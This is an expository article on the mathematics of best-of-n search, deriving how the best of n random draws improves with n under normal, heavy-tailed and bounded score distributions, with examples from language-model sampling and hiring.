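# Best-of-n search: how the best of n random candidates improves as n grows

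## What best-of-n search is and the law it obeys exactly

Best-of-n search draws n candidates at random, scores each one and keeps the one with the highest score. People do it when they test-drive five cars and buy the one they liked most. Statisticians have studied the largest of n random draws since the 1920s, and since about 2020 the method has become a common way to get better answers from a language model. The model generates several answers to a question, a second program scores them, and the user sees only the winner. Every draw comes from the same source, whatever the earlier candidates scored. This makes the search wasteful, but it also means that one short formula describes the winner exactly for every n.

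*Sampling with Costs* (Skufca and ben-Avraham, 2018) begins with the example of an academic hiring committee. The applications on file all look strong, so the committee invites n applicants to interview and hires the one who interviews best. The pool of applicants is the *base distribution*, the distribution from which a single candidate comes before any selection. The interview mark is the *score*. A candidate's *rank* is the fraction of the base distribution that the candidate equals or beats, so a candidate with rank 0.9 is at least as good as 90% of the pool. The k-th lowest of the n scores is the k-th *order statistic*, and the winner's score is the n-th, or maximum. The *tail* is the high end of the score distribution, and it is heavier when probability falls off more slowly there. A pool with a few applicants far above everyone else has a heavier tail than a pool in which the best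 are only slightly better than the good.

Everything below assumes that the draws are independent and come from one distribution. A committee that interviews three students of the same professor violates independence, at least slightly. A language model that answers the same prompt n times with fresh randomness meets both conditions by construction. The score is whatever the searcher ranks by. A later section covers the separate question of whether people who interview well make good colleagues.

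### The law of the maximum

Let F(x) be the probability that a single draw scores x or less. The best of n draws scores x or less exactly when all n of them do, and for independent draws the probabilities multiply:

P(best of n ≤ x) = F(x)^n

If scores are normally distributed (a bell curve), about 84.1% of draws fall below the point one standard deviation above the mean. The probability that all ten of ten draws fall below that point is 0.841^10, or about 0.18, so the best of ten exceeds it about 82% of the time.

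Differentiating the law gives the density of the best draw, n·F(x)^(n−1)·f(x), where f is the density of a single draw. Skufca and ben-Avraham also derive it by counting. One draw must land at x and the other n−1 below it, and any of the n draws can be the one at x.

When selection is repeated, the exponents multiply. If ten people each run a best-of-10 search and someone then keeps the best of the ten winners, the final score follows (F^10)^10 = F^100, the same law as for one best-of-100 search. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) uses this to train language models. It trains a model to imitate the winners of its own best-of-2 search, then repeats the process with the improved model as the new base. Ten perfect rounds would give a model whose single answers have the same distribution as the winners of a best-of-1,024 search over the original.

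### The winner's rank

F differs from one problem to the next, but it drops out when we use ranks instead of scores. Suppose the score distribution is continuous, so that ties have probability zero. For any u between 0 and 1, let x be the score with F(x) = u. A candidate has rank u or less exactly when it scores x or less, which happens with probability F(x) = u. So the rank of a single draw is uniform between 0 and 1, whatever the shape of the score distribution. This is nearly a tautology, since 30% of the pool is always in the bottom 30% of the pool.

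When ranks are uniform between 0 and 1, the best of n candidates has a rank of u or less with probability u^n. The density of its rank is n·u^(n−1), and the mean is the integral of u·n·u^(n−1) from 0 to 1, which equals n/(n+1). The average rank is therefore 0.9 for the best of nine and 0.99 for the best of 99.

The same fraction is the winner's chance of beating one fresh draw, because a candidate of rank u beats a fresh draw with probability u. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give an argument that needs no integral. If the fresh draw is added to the other n, each of the n+1 draws is equally likely to be the highest. The fresh draw is the highest with probability 1/(n+1), so the winner of the original n beats it with probability n/(n+1).

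Raising the number of draws from n−1 to n therefore adds 1/(n(n+1)) to the average rank. The tenth draw adds just under one percentage point, and the hundredth adds about a hundredth of a point. Skufca and ben-Avraham use this to derive a stopping rule. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and a, and each draw costs c, the best n is roughly the square root of a/c. If a is $10,000 and each draw costs $100, the rule gives ten draws. The exact answer is nine, because the tenth draw would add only $91 on average.

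Ranks are useful because raw scores often have no fixed scale. Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026), in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, wanted a program to decide whether a second batch of a language model's answers was worth the wait. They converted each answer's score to its rank, because scores on one prompt are not comparable with scores on another, and weighed the expected gain in rank against the delay.

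The exact law assumes that candidates never tie. Suppose the score is pass or fail and half of all single answers pass. A large search then almost certainly returns a passing answer, but a fresh draw ties with it half the time. If a tie counts as half a win, the search's win rate against a fresh draws levels off at 75% instead of approaching 100%. Beirami and colleagues prove that n/(n+1) is an upper bound in general, and ties can only lower the win rate. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, describe a way to make ranks uniform again by giving each tied candidate a random rank within the range the tie covers. In this example, failing answers get a random rank between 0 and 0.5, and passing answers get one between 0.5 and 1. This makes proofs easier, but a passing answer with an assigned rank of 0.98 is no better than one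 with 0.51.

### The chance of reaching the top fraction

Often a searcher wants to know how likely the search is to turn up a candidate from the top fraction a of the base distribution. One draw misses with probability 1−a, and all n miss with probability (1−a)^n, so the chance of at least one hit is

1 − (1−a)^n

Ten random draws all miss the top 5% with probability 0.95^10 ≈ 0.60, which leaves a 40% chance that at least one lands in it. Sixty draws all miss with probability 0.95^60 ≈ 0.046, which raises that chance to 95.4%. In general, a 95% chance of reaching the top fraction a takes about 3/a draws, which is 60 for the top 5% and 300 for the top 1%.

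The formula does not depend on the size of the space or its number of dimensions. Bergstra and Bengio (2012), in *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, relied on this when comparing ways to choose hyper-parameters, the settings (such as the learning rate) that an engineer fixes before training a neural network. In one simulation they hid a target region filling 1% of a space of three or five dimensions. Random search finds such a target within T trials with probability 1 − 0.99^T, which is 63% at 100 trials, whatever the target's shape. Most regular grids did worse, especially on long thin targets, which a grid tends to hit several times or not at all. A Sobol sequence, which is designed to spread its points evenly, beat random search by a few percentage points.

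Engineers use the same arithmetic to bound a risk. They run a simulation with random inputs and want a number that exceeds the 95th percentile of the output with 95% confidence. The largest of 59 runs is enough, by a rule that the documentation of OpenTURNS, a software library for uncertainty analysis, calls Wilks' formula. With 58 runs the confidence is 94.9%. Hallee and Metzroth (2017) report in *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods* that the nuclear industry commonly uses this rule, and they warn that the resulting bound tends to lie well above the true 95th percentile. The bound is high because the maximum of 59 draws has an average rank of 59/60, so it typically lies beyond the 98th percentile.

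### The one-in-n level

The best of a million random draws is roughly a one-in-a-million draw, and the blog essay *The power of selection* makes this precise. The *one-in-n level* is the score that a single draw exceeds with probability 1/n. Among n draws, the expected number that exceed it is n × 1/n = 1, but some searches have several such draws and others have none, so at least one is not guaranteed. Putting a = 1/n in the formula above gives the probability of at least one as 1 − (1 − 1/n)^n. As n grows, (1 − 1/n)^n approaches 1/e, where e ≈ 2.718 is the base of natural logarithms, so the probability that the best draw exceeds the one-in-n level approaches 1 − 1/e, or about 63%.

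| n | Average rank of the winner | Chance of reaching the top 5% | Chance of reaching the top 1% | Chance of passing the one-in-n level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.909 | 40.1% | 9.6% | 65.1% |
| 60 | 0.984 | 95.4% | 45.3% | 63.5% |
| 100 | 0.990 | 99.4% | 63.4% | 63.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 63.2% |

The last column barely changes, so the level is a good yardstick for a typical winner. But individual searches vary widely around it. In about 5% of best-of-100 searches, the winner is no rarer than one in 33 (0.97^100 ≈ 0.048), and in another 5% it is rarer than one in 2,000.

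### How far selection can shift the odds

The *density ratio* of an outcome is its probability after selection divided by its probability under the base distribution. For best-of-n, this ratio never exceeds n, because the winner can have a given property only if at least one of the n draws has it. The probability of that is at most the sum of the n separate probabilities, which is n times the probability for a single draw. Sriraman and Block prove the same bound for each individual outcome in language models.

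The two-line proof doesn't use the score, so the cap holds for any rule that returns one of its n draws, even one designed to pick the worst. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in a million tries, a best-of-100 search returns one with probability at most 1 in 10,000, however bad the scoring is.

For continuous scores, Sessa and colleagues show that a candidate of rank u becomes exactly n·u^(n−1) times as likely. With n = 10, the factor is 10 at the top rank and falls to 1 at a rank of about 0.77, so candidates below that rank become less likely. A median candidate becomes about 51 times rarer. There is no similar limit on how much rarer a candidate can become, and a mediocre outcome becomes arbitrarily rare as n grows.

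Factors like these are easier to handle as logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. A best-of-10 search over the winners of best-of-10 searches raises n from 10 to 100, which doubles its logarithm. The unit of the natural logarithm is the *nat*, which corresponds to a factor of e. A bit corresponds to a factor of two, so a nat is about 1.44 bits. A density ratio of 100 is 4.6 nats.

The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* measures the whole shift as one number, the average of the logarithm of the density ratio over the selected distribution. It is zero if selection changes nothing and positive otherwise. In the pass-or-fail case, a best-of-2 search raises the chance of a pass from 1/2 to 3/4 and cuts the chance of a fail from 1/2 to 1/4. The density ratios are 1.5 and 0.5, so the divergence is 0.75·ln 1.5 + 0.25·ln 0.5, or about 0.13 nats. Since no density ratio exceeds n, the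 divergence of best-of-n cannot exceed ln n. A later section derives the exact formula for continuous scores, which gives a somewhat lower value.

### Rank and score

Best-of-n search picks the same winner if every score is doubled or cubed. More generally, *Whether or Where?* (2026) states that no strictly increasing recalibration of the score changes the outcome. The search uses only the order of the candidates, so the winner's rank improves along the same curve for every continuous distribution. Going from 10 draws to 1,000 raises the winner's average rank from 0.909 to 0.999.

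How much this improvement in rank raises the score depends on the quantile function Q(u), which gives the score of a candidate at rank u. The winner's expected score is the average of Q(u) weighted by n·u^(n−1), as *Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?* (2026) derives for image generators. As n grows, nearly all the weight concentrates near u = 1, so the result depends on the upper tail of the score distribution.

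If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, going from 10 draws to 1,000 raises the expected best score from 90.9 to 99.9, and it can't exceed 100. Normally distributed scores have no ceiling, but the expected best score grows only about as fast as the square root of the logarithm of n. Skufca and ben-Avraham also consider a fat-tailed case, in which the chance of exceeding x falls off as a power of x. If that chance is 1/x², the same increase in draws raises the expected best score from about 5.7 to about 56.

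## How the best of n normal draws grows (from 1925)

In 1925 the English statistician L. H. C. Tippett published tables for the largest of n draws from a normal distribution. He was working on the *range* of a sample, the gap between its largest and smallest values. The range is the quickest measure of spread for a handful of observations, but it grows with sample size, so converting it into a standard deviation requires knowing how fast it grows. Elfving (1947), in *The Asymptotical Distribution of Range in Samples from a Normal Population*, notes that the distribution function of the range involves an integral that has no exact solution beyond n = 2. Tippett evaluated it numerically. Harter (1961) describes one of the tables, which gives the probability that the largest of n draws falls below a given value, to seven decimal places, for sixteen sample sizes from 3 to 1,000. Each entry is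 F(x)^n, where F is the normal distribution function.

Let a_n be the expected maximum of n independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. By symmetry, the expected minimum is −a_n, so the expected range is 2·a_n. For ten draws, a_n is about 1.54, so an engineer can estimate the standard deviation by measuring ten parts and dividing their range by 3.08.

The same numbers apply to every normal distribution. If scores have mean μ and standard deviation σ, the best of n averages μ + σ·a_n. For example, if interview marks are normally distributed with mean 60 and standard deviation 10, the best mark among ten applicants averages 75.4 and the best among 100 averages 85.1.

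The maximum of n draws has density n·φ(z)·Φ(z)^(n−1), where φ is the standard normal density and Φ is its cumulative distribution function. Its mean, a_n, is the integral of z times this density over all z. For n = 2 this equals 1/√π, or about 0.564. The integral has no closed form for general n, but a computer can evaluate it quickly, and the web essay *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* lists the results for every n up to 200.

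### Two routes to √(2 ln n)

A simple formula shows the growth more clearly than a table. It can be derived from the one-in-n level, the score u that a single draw exceeds with probability 1/n. The probability that a normal draw exceeds u falls off roughly as exp(−u²/2). Setting this equal to 1/n and taking logarithms gives u²/2 = ln n, so u is roughly √(2 ln n). The best of n draws usually lands near this level, which suggests a_n ≈ √(2 ln n).

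The other way gives a strict upper bound. Let M be the largest of the n draws Z_1, …, Z_n, and let t be any positive number.

1. The exponential function is convex, so exp(t·a_n) is at most the average of exp(t·M). This is Jensen's inequality.
2. exp(t·M) is one of the n positive numbers exp(t·Z_i), so it is at most their sum.
3. The average of exp(t·Z) for a single standard normal draw, its moment generating function, is exp(t²/2). The sum therefore averages n·exp(t²/2).

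Together these steps give exp(t·a_n) ≤ n·exp(t²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives a_n ≤ (ln n)/t + t/2. The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 ln n), which gives a_n ≤ √(2 ln n).

The bound holds for every n. Its proof doesn't assume independence, so it also applies to correlated draws as long as each one is standard normal. But the proof doesn't guarantee that the bound is tight, and for any practical n it is well above the true value.

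### Why the simple formula overshoots

The first derivation's rough tail estimate, exp(−u²/2), is too large because it omits the divisor u·√(2π). At a distance t beyond u, the normal density is φ(u)·exp(−ut − t²/2). For large u, this decays almost exponentially in t at rate u, so the area beyond u is about φ(u)/u, or exp(−u²/2)/(u·√(2π)).

At u = √(2 ln n), the divisor is √(4π ln n), so the chance that a draw exceeds u is smaller than 1/n by about that factor. For n = 100, u is 3.03 standard deviations, which about one draw in 830 exceeds. For n = 1,000,000, u is 5.26, which about one draw in 13.6 million exceeds.

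The size of the error tells us how far to move down. Near u the tail grows by a factor of e for each step of 1/u toward the mean. Making up a factor of √(4π ln n) takes ln √(4π ln n) such steps, so the one-in-n level is approximately

√(2 ln n) − (ln ln n + ln 4π) / (2√(2 ln n))

The average winner lies slightly above the one-in-n level, u. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) derives the size of the gap. The chance that one draw exceeds u + t/u is about e^(−t)/n, so the chance that none of the n draws does is about (1 − e^(−t)/n)^n, which approaches exp(−e^(−t)) as n grows. This is the Gumbel distribution, one of the limit laws in the next section, and its mean is about 0.577. Since u is about √(2 ln n), the average winner is about 0.577/√(2 ln n) above u.

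| n | Exact a_n | √(2 ln n) | Overshoot | With the correction | With the correction and the Gumbel mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.564 | 1.177 | 0.613 | 0.258 | 0.748 |
| 10 | 1.539 | 2.146 | 0.607 | 1.362 | 1.631 |
| 100 | 2.508 | 3.035 | 0.527 | 2.366 | 2.556 |
| 1,000 | 3.241 | 3.717 | 0.475 | 3.116 | 3.272 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.863 | 5.257 | 0.394 | 4.766 | 4.876 |

The overshoot shrinks very slowly and is still 0.39 standard deviations, or 8% of the true value, at a million draws. With both adjustments, the error is about 0.05 at n = 100. For quick work, Wang and colleagues recommend a 1958 approximation by the statistician Gunnar Blom, the normal quantile at (n − 0.375)/(n + 0.25). It is within 0.03 of the exact value at the sizes they use.

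### Slow convergence

Fisher and Tippett reported in 1928 that the maximum of normal draws approaches its limiting distribution with "extreme slowness". For samples of 60 to 1,000 draws, they compared the maximum's actual distribution with a "penultimate" one, whose shape parameter shrinks to zero as n grows.

Hall (1979), in *On the rate of convergence of normal extremes*, studied how slowly the distribution of the maximum approaches the Gumbel distribution. To compare the two, one subtracts a centre from the maximum and divides by a scale, both of which depend on n. Hall proved that even with the best choice of centre and scale, the largest error in the cumulative probability shrinks in proportion to 1/ln n, so squaring the number of draws only halves it. Nair (1981), in *Asymptotic Distribution and Moments of Normal Extremes*, also derived convergence rates for the moments of the maximum,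 the first of which is a_n.

The error can be small even when it shrinks slowly. Gasull, Jolis and Utzet (2013), in *On the norming constants for normal maxima*, point out that Hall's upper bound, 3/ln n, is above 1 and therefore uninformative for n up to 20, so they computed the actual errors. With the centre and scale in Hall's proof, the error is about 5.3 percentage points at n = 1,000 and still 1.5 at ten billion. If the centre is instead the exact one-in-n level u and the scale is u/(1+u²), the error is only 1.8 points at n = 10 and 1.5 at n = 1,000. A good choice of constants therefore gives a decent fit even at small n, but the fit barely improves as n grows.

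The explicit formula above is a worse choice. Ma and Tian (2025), in *Revisit on the Convergence Rate of Normal Extremes*, show that with this formula as the centre and 1/√(2 ln n) as the scale, the error shrinks as (ln ln n)²/(16e·ln n), slower than Hall's rate. Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, used the same constants in a simulation with 10,000 searches at each n, and they describe the Gumbel fit as close from n = 32 onward. At n = 32 the curves look alike, but the cumulative probabilities still differ by up to about 6 percentage points, and the Gumbel approximation puts the average best draw at 2.14 instead of the exact 2.07. That is accurate enough for Faria and Smith's purpose, a rough formula for how hard best-of-n pushes a language model toward high scores, but computing the integral is better for anyone who needs a_n itself.

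### Slower than logarithmic

For normal scores, a_n grows as the square root of the logarithm of n, so people are wrong when they say, as they often do, that the gains from best-of-n are logarithmic. A web page from San José State University shows how this mistake can arise. Its author speculates that n times the derivative of the expected maximum settles at a constant β, which would make the maximum grow as β·ln n. For normal scores this product is about 1/√(2 ln n), which falls toward zero as n grows.

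Over a modest range of n the two laws are hard to tell apart. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* fits a straight line in ln n to the exact values from n = 2 to 300 and gets 0.659 + 0.396·ln n, which explains 98.9% of the variance. But the line is too high at both ends and too low in the middle, as one would expect when fitting a straight line to a curve that bends down. The error is much larger when the line is extrapolated. At a million draws it predicts that the best draw will average 6.13 standard deviations, but the true figure is 4.86. An average of 6.13 would take more than a billion draws.

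Skufca and ben-Avraham also remark that the benefit grows roughly like log n. They base this on the rise from 1.54 at ten draws to 2.38 at 70, but that range is too short to tell the growth laws apart. The best draw does grow logarithmically for some distributions with heavier tails, which the next section covers.

The difference shows up clearly in what each doubling of n adds. Under a logarithmic law every doubling is worth the same. For normal scores the gain is

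√(2 ln 2n) − √(2 ln n) ≈ ln 2 / √(2 ln n)

which shrinks as n grows. In exact values, going from 10 draws to 20 adds 0.33 standard deviations, from 100 to 200 adds 0.24, from 1,000 to 2,000 adds 0.19, and from one million to two million adds 0.14. The decline is gentle, but the price of each doubling doubles too. The second million draws adds less than half as much as the second ten.

Turning the formula around gives the number of draws that a target requires. If √(2 ln n) = z, then n = exp(z²/2). Since the formula overshoots a_n, this is too optimistic:

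| Target for the average winner (standard deviations) | exp(z²/2) | Draws actually needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 28 |
| 3 | 90 | about 440 |
| 4 | 3,000 | about 18,500 |
| 5 | 268,000 | about 2 million |

The rough formula is too low by a factor of four to eight here, but its main pattern is right. Moving the target from z to z + 1 multiplies n by about exp(z + 1/2), so each further standard deviation requires a larger multiple than the one before. Going from 2 to 3 standard deviations takes about 16 times as many draws, and going from 4 to 5 takes more than 100 times as many.

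### When each draw has a cost

The stopping rule that Skufca and ben-Avraham applied to evenly spread scores also works for normal scores. If each draw subtracts c from the final score, the best n is the largest for which σ·(a_n − a_(n−1)) exceeds c. Differentiating √(2 ln n) shows that the n-th draw adds about σ/(n√(2 ln n)) to the expected best score, so the best n roughly solves n·√(2 ln n) = σ/c.

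Suppose the value of a candidate has a standard deviation of $10,000 and each draw costs $100. The search should continue until a_n rises by less than 0.01 per draw. The 40th draw adds 0.0102 and the 41st adds 0.0099, so the best number of draws is 40. The rough equation gives 37. Skufca and ben-Avraham also drop the slowly varying square root, which leaves n ≈ σ/c, or 100 draws. That is the right order of magnitude, but the 60 extra draws cost $6,000 and improve the average winner by only about $3,470.

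Lowering the cost of each draw justifies a much longer search but improves the winner only modestly. In Skufca and ben-Avraham's example, ten draws are optimal at the original cost per draw. Cutting that cost to a tenth makes 70 draws optimal, which raises the average winner from 1.54 to 2.38 standard deviations above the mean.

They also prove that it is best to examine either at least three candidates or none. Under their accounting, taking one candidate unseen costs nothing, while examining n candidates costs n·c. Any three draws form three possible pairs. The highest draw is the larger in two of those pairs, and the middle draw is the larger in the third. The middle draw averages zero by symmetry, so a_2 = (2/3)·a_3. Three draws therefore have 1.5 times the expected maximum of two, and they also cost 1.5 times as much. So if two draws give any net gain over picking blindly, three give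 1.5 times that gain.

A searcher who sees each score before paying for the next draw can do better than with any fixed n. If the best score so far is z standard deviations above the mean, one more draw improves it on average by σ·(φ(z) − z·(1 − Φ(z))), and the search should continue while this exceeds c. With σ = $10,000 and c = $100 as before, the searcher stops at the first candidate more than about 1.94 standard deviations above the mean. This takes 38 draws on average and nets about $19,400 over a random pick after costs, compared with about $17,600 for the fixed search of 40. The searcher saves money by stopping when a good candidate comes early, and keeps drawing when none has. Because the number of draws depends on the scores, this is not strictly best-of-n search, and F^n no longer gives the distribution of the winner's score.

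### Choosing between two generators

The best of n averages μ + σ·a_n, and a_n grows with n, so a generator with a lower mean can still give a better result in a large search if its scores vary more.

Suppose one generator has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and another has mean −1 and standard deviation 1.5. If the best of n draws from the first averages a_n, the best of n from the second averages 1.5·a_n − 1, which is higher when a_n exceeds 2. At 27 draws a_n is 1.998, so the two are almost level, and from 28 draws on the second has the higher average. At 10 draws, the best averages 1.54 from the first and 1.31 from the second. At 1,000 draws, the averages are 3.24 and 3.86.

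In general, the lower-mean generator has the higher expected best draw when a_n exceeds the difference in means divided by the difference in standard deviations. The number of draws required grows very quickly with this ratio. If the second generator's mean were −2 instead of −1, a_n would have to exceed 4, which would take about 18,500 draws instead of 28.

A single generator can also produce a mixture. Faria and Smith found that a language model's scores on a single prompt tend to form two normal clusters. When n is large, nearly all the winners come from the cluster with the wider spread. If that cluster contains a fraction w of the answers, the search behaves roughly like a best-of-wn search over that cluster alone. With w = 1/10, the best of a thousand draws is about as good as the best of a hundred draws from that cluster.

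The same reasoning applies when one generator uses ten times as much of the budget per draw as another, and so gets a tenth as many draws. If their spreads are equal, its mean must be higher by σ·(a_n − a_(n/10)) to match the other's expected best, where n is the number of draws the budget allows from the other generator. Wang and colleagues put this difference at 1.30σ for n = 20, 0.97σ for n = 100 and 0.73σ for n = 1,000. A higher-quality generator is easier to justify as the budget grows, because each further draw from the other adds less.

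They tested the idea on 12 long tasks, including writing fast code for graphics chips and formalising mathematical proofs. The smaller draw was one AI agent running a 27-billion-parameter language model, usually for 12 hours, and the larger draw was a team of ten such agents that shared notes. The best of ten teams beat the best of 100 lone agents on 10 of the 12 tasks. On one machine-learning task, lone agents averaged 52.1 points with a standard deviation of 11.8, and teams averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5. The normal formula predicts 52.1 + 2.508 × 11.8 = 81.7 for the best of 100 agents and 79.0 + 1.539 × 8.5 = 92.1 for the best of ten teams. The measured values were 81.5 and 95.1.

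On the same task, letting each agent work for 12 hours instead of six halves the number of agents that a budget buys. The average score would have to rise by about 3.4 points to make up for having half as many agents, but it rose by only 0.7.

The formula correctly predicted whether teams or lone agents would win on nine of the 12 tasks, and it failed most badly where scores were far from normally distributed. On a task about placing advertisements on a grid, many lone agents failed outright. These failures inflated the standard deviation to 17.9 points around a mean of 62.0, so the formula predicts 106.9 for the best of 100, on a scale that stops at 100. The measured value was 77.3. The prediction was too high because the standard deviation includes spread below the mean, which doesn't help a search for the maximum.

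## How other tails change the growth rate (from 1928)

The slow growth in the previous section comes from the normal distribution's tail, which thins out very quickly. Mathematicians worked out what happens with other tails over several years. Maurice Fréchet described one limiting distribution for the maximum in 1927, and in 1928 Fisher and Tippett derived the form that any such limit must take. In 1943 Boris Gnedenko proved that there are only three families of limits and gave the conditions under which a score distribution leads to each.

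### Why only three limits are possible

The distribution of the best of n draws keeps shifting as n grows, so it can settle down only after rescaling with a centre and scale that depend on n, as in the previous section. Suppose the rescaled maximum approaches some distribution G that is not a single point. A search of 10,000 draws is the same as picking the best result from 100 searches of 100 draws each. The best draw in each smaller search roughly follows G, apart from a shift and a stretch, so the best of all 100 roughly follows G^100 with the same shift and stretch. But this is also the best of 10,000 draws, so it must roughly follow G with a different shift and stretch.

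Almost no distribution G satisfies this stability condition, which requires the best of m draws from G to have the same distribution as s·X + c, where X is a single draw from G and the numbers s and c depend only on m.

1. The best of six draws is the better of two best-of-threes, so stretches multiply: s(6) = s(2)·s(3). This forces s(m) = m^γ for some constant γ.
2. If γ = 0, there is no stretch and the shifts add: c(6) = c(2) + c(3). The shift must then be proportional to ln m, which gives the Gumbel family.
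3. If γ is not 0, the rule s·x + c leaves one point x₀ where it was, the same point for every m. The chance that the best of m draws is at or below x₀ is G(x₀)^m, and by the stability condition it must also equal G(x₀). Only 0 and 1 equal their own powers, so x₀ is either a floor or a ceiling. With a floor, the best draw moves away from it by a factor of m^γ, which gives the Fréchet family. With a ceiling, the gap below it shrinks by a power of m, which gives the Weibull family.

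Fisher and Tippett counted two main types, one with a shape parameter h and the other its limit as h goes to zero. Later authors counted three because they split the first type according to whether the distribution has a floor or a ceiling.

| Family | Limit G(x) | Best of m draws from G | Condition on the score's tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fréchet | exp(−x^(−α)) for x > 0 | A single draw times m^(1/α) | Doubling a high score x divides the chance of exceeding it by about 2^α |
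| Gumbel | exp(−e^(−x)) | A single draw plus ln m | Above a high threshold, the excess is nearly exponential, on a scale that may change with the threshold |
| Weibull | exp(−\|x\|^α) for x < 0 | A single draw's gap below the ceiling, divided by m^(1/α) | Scores have a ceiling, and the chance of landing within t of it shrinks as t^α |

The normal distribution belongs to the Gumbel family because its excess over a high threshold u is nearly exponential with scale 1/u. The family also includes distributions with much heavier tails than the normal, and some with a maximum score, if the probability falls to zero fast enough near that maximum.

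The theorem resembles the central limit theorem, which explains why averages tend toward a normal distribution, but it only gives the form of the limit if one exists. Some distributions have none. *The Ratio of the Extreme to the Sum in a Random Sequence* (Downey and Wright, 1994) discusses a score that exceeds x with probability 1/ln x. In large samples, the largest such draw makes up almost the whole sum, and no shifting and stretching gives it a limit. Pass-or-fail scores also have no limit, because the best of many draws is almost always a pass.

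### One example for each growth rate

If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of n averages n/(n+1). The average gap below the ceiling of 1 is therefore 1/(n+1), and doubling n roughly halves it. The gap can shrink more slowly for other distributions with a ceiling. If the density falls in a straight line to zero at the ceiling, the chance that a draw lands within a small distance t of it is proportional to t². The average gap then shrinks as 1/√n, so halving it takes about four times as many draws.

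Exponential scores with mean 1 have an average maximum of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, the harmonic number H_n, as Balakrishnan, Buono and Longobardi (2020) note in *On cumulative entropies in terms of moments of order statistics*. The same sum gives the average time until the last of n light bulbs fails, if their lifetimes are exponential with a mean of one year. The first bulb fails after 1/n of a year on average. Because a bulb with an exponential lifetime is as good as new however long it has burned, the next fails after a further 1/(n−1) of a year on average, and so on until the last bulb, which lasts one more year on average. These waits add up to H_n, which is about ln n + 0.577. The average maximum therefore grows logarithmically, a law that people often mistakenly attribute to normal scores. Going from 10 draws to 20 adds 0.67, going from 100 to 200 adds 0.69, and the gain per doubling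 approaches ln 2, or about 0.693, as n grows.

A Pareto score exceeds x with probability x^(−α), for x of 1 or more. The one-in-n level is n^(1/α), and the best draw is roughly this level times a draw from the Fréchet limit. A Fréchet draw has the same distribution as E^(−1/α), where E is exponential with mean 1. Its average is therefore the integral of t^(−1/α)·e^(−t) over positive t. This is Γ(1−1/α), a value of the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The average maximum is thus about

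Γ(1−1/α)·n^(1/α)

and each doubling of n multiplies it by 2^(1/α). With α = 3 the factor is 1.26, and the average maximum is 2.9 at ten draws, 6.3 at 100 and 13.5 at 1,000.

A smaller α means a heavier tail. Downey and Wright quote measurements of Unix process running times with a tail exponent of about 1.12. At that exponent, doubling the number of processes raises the expected running time of the longest one by about 85%. If α is 1 or less, the maximum has an infinite mean for every n, even for a single draw.

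Many growth rates lie between logarithms and powers of n. Raising an exponential draw to the power a gives a score that exceeds x with probability exp(−x^(1/a)). Downey and Wright show that its average maximum grows as (ln n)^a. With a = 1/2, it grows as the square root of ln n, as it does for the normal distribution. With a = 2, each doubling of n adds more than the one before. Going from 10 draws to 20 adds 4.4 to the average maximum, and going from 100 to 200 adds 7.6.

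The lognormal distribution, which is the distribution of the exponential of a normal draw, outgrows all of these. Its one-in-n level is roughly exp(√(2 ln n)), whereas (ln n)^a = exp(a·ln ln n), and the square root of ln n eventually exceeds any multiple of ln ln n. The lognormal's level eventually falls below any positive power of n, because n^ε = exp(ε·ln n) and any positive multiple of ln n eventually exceeds √(2 ln n). Yet the lognormal belongs to the Gumbel family, just as the normal does. The family determines the shape of the winner's distribution after rescaling, but constrains how fast the winner improves much less.

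If the underlying normal has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the best of 10 lognormal draws averages 5.6, the best of 100 averages 13.6, and the best of 1,000 averages 27.4. To make these examples comparable, the table gives the average best draw in standard deviations above the mean of its distribution. It uses α = 3 for the Pareto because the standard deviation is infinite when α is 2 or less.

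| Score distribution | n = 10 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | Effect of doubling a large n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.7 | Halves the gap to the ceiling |
| Normal | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.2 | Adds a slowly shrinking amount |
| Exponential | 1.9 | 4.2 | 6.5 | Adds 0.69 |
| Lognormal | 1.8 | 5.5 | 11.9 | Multiplies the score by a factor that slowly falls toward 1 |
| Pareto, α = 3 | 1.7 | 5.5 | 13.9 | Multiplies the score by 1.26 |

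At ten draws the differences are small, and the exponential is ahead of both heavier tails. Much of the Pareto's standard deviation comes from rare, very high scores, which a search of ten usually misses. By 1,000 draws the Pareto is far ahead.

One inequality explains most of this pattern. Let c be the one-in-n level. The winner exceeds c by at most the total amount by which all the draws above c exceed it. On average one draw in the search exceeds c, so the average winner is at most c plus the *mean excess*, the average amount by which a draw above c exceeds it. For non-negative scores, Downey and Wright also give a lower bound, which is about 63% of this upper bound. The mean excess shrinks as about 1/c for normal scores and stays at 1 for exponential scores. For Pareto scores, which are heavy-tailed, it is c/(α−1), so it grows in proportion to c.

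### The most that a finite variance allows

How good could the best of n be if we knew only the mean μ and the standard deviation σ? R. L. Plackett had found the largest possible range, and Moriguti the largest possible maximum for symmetric distributions. In 1954 two neighbouring papers in the same issue of a statistics journal dealt with arbitrary distributions: Gumbel's *The Maxima of the Mean Largest Value and of the Range* and Hartley and David's *Universal Bounds for Mean Range and Extreme Observation*. For every distribution with finite variance, the average maximum is at most

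μ + σ·(n−1)/√(2n−1)

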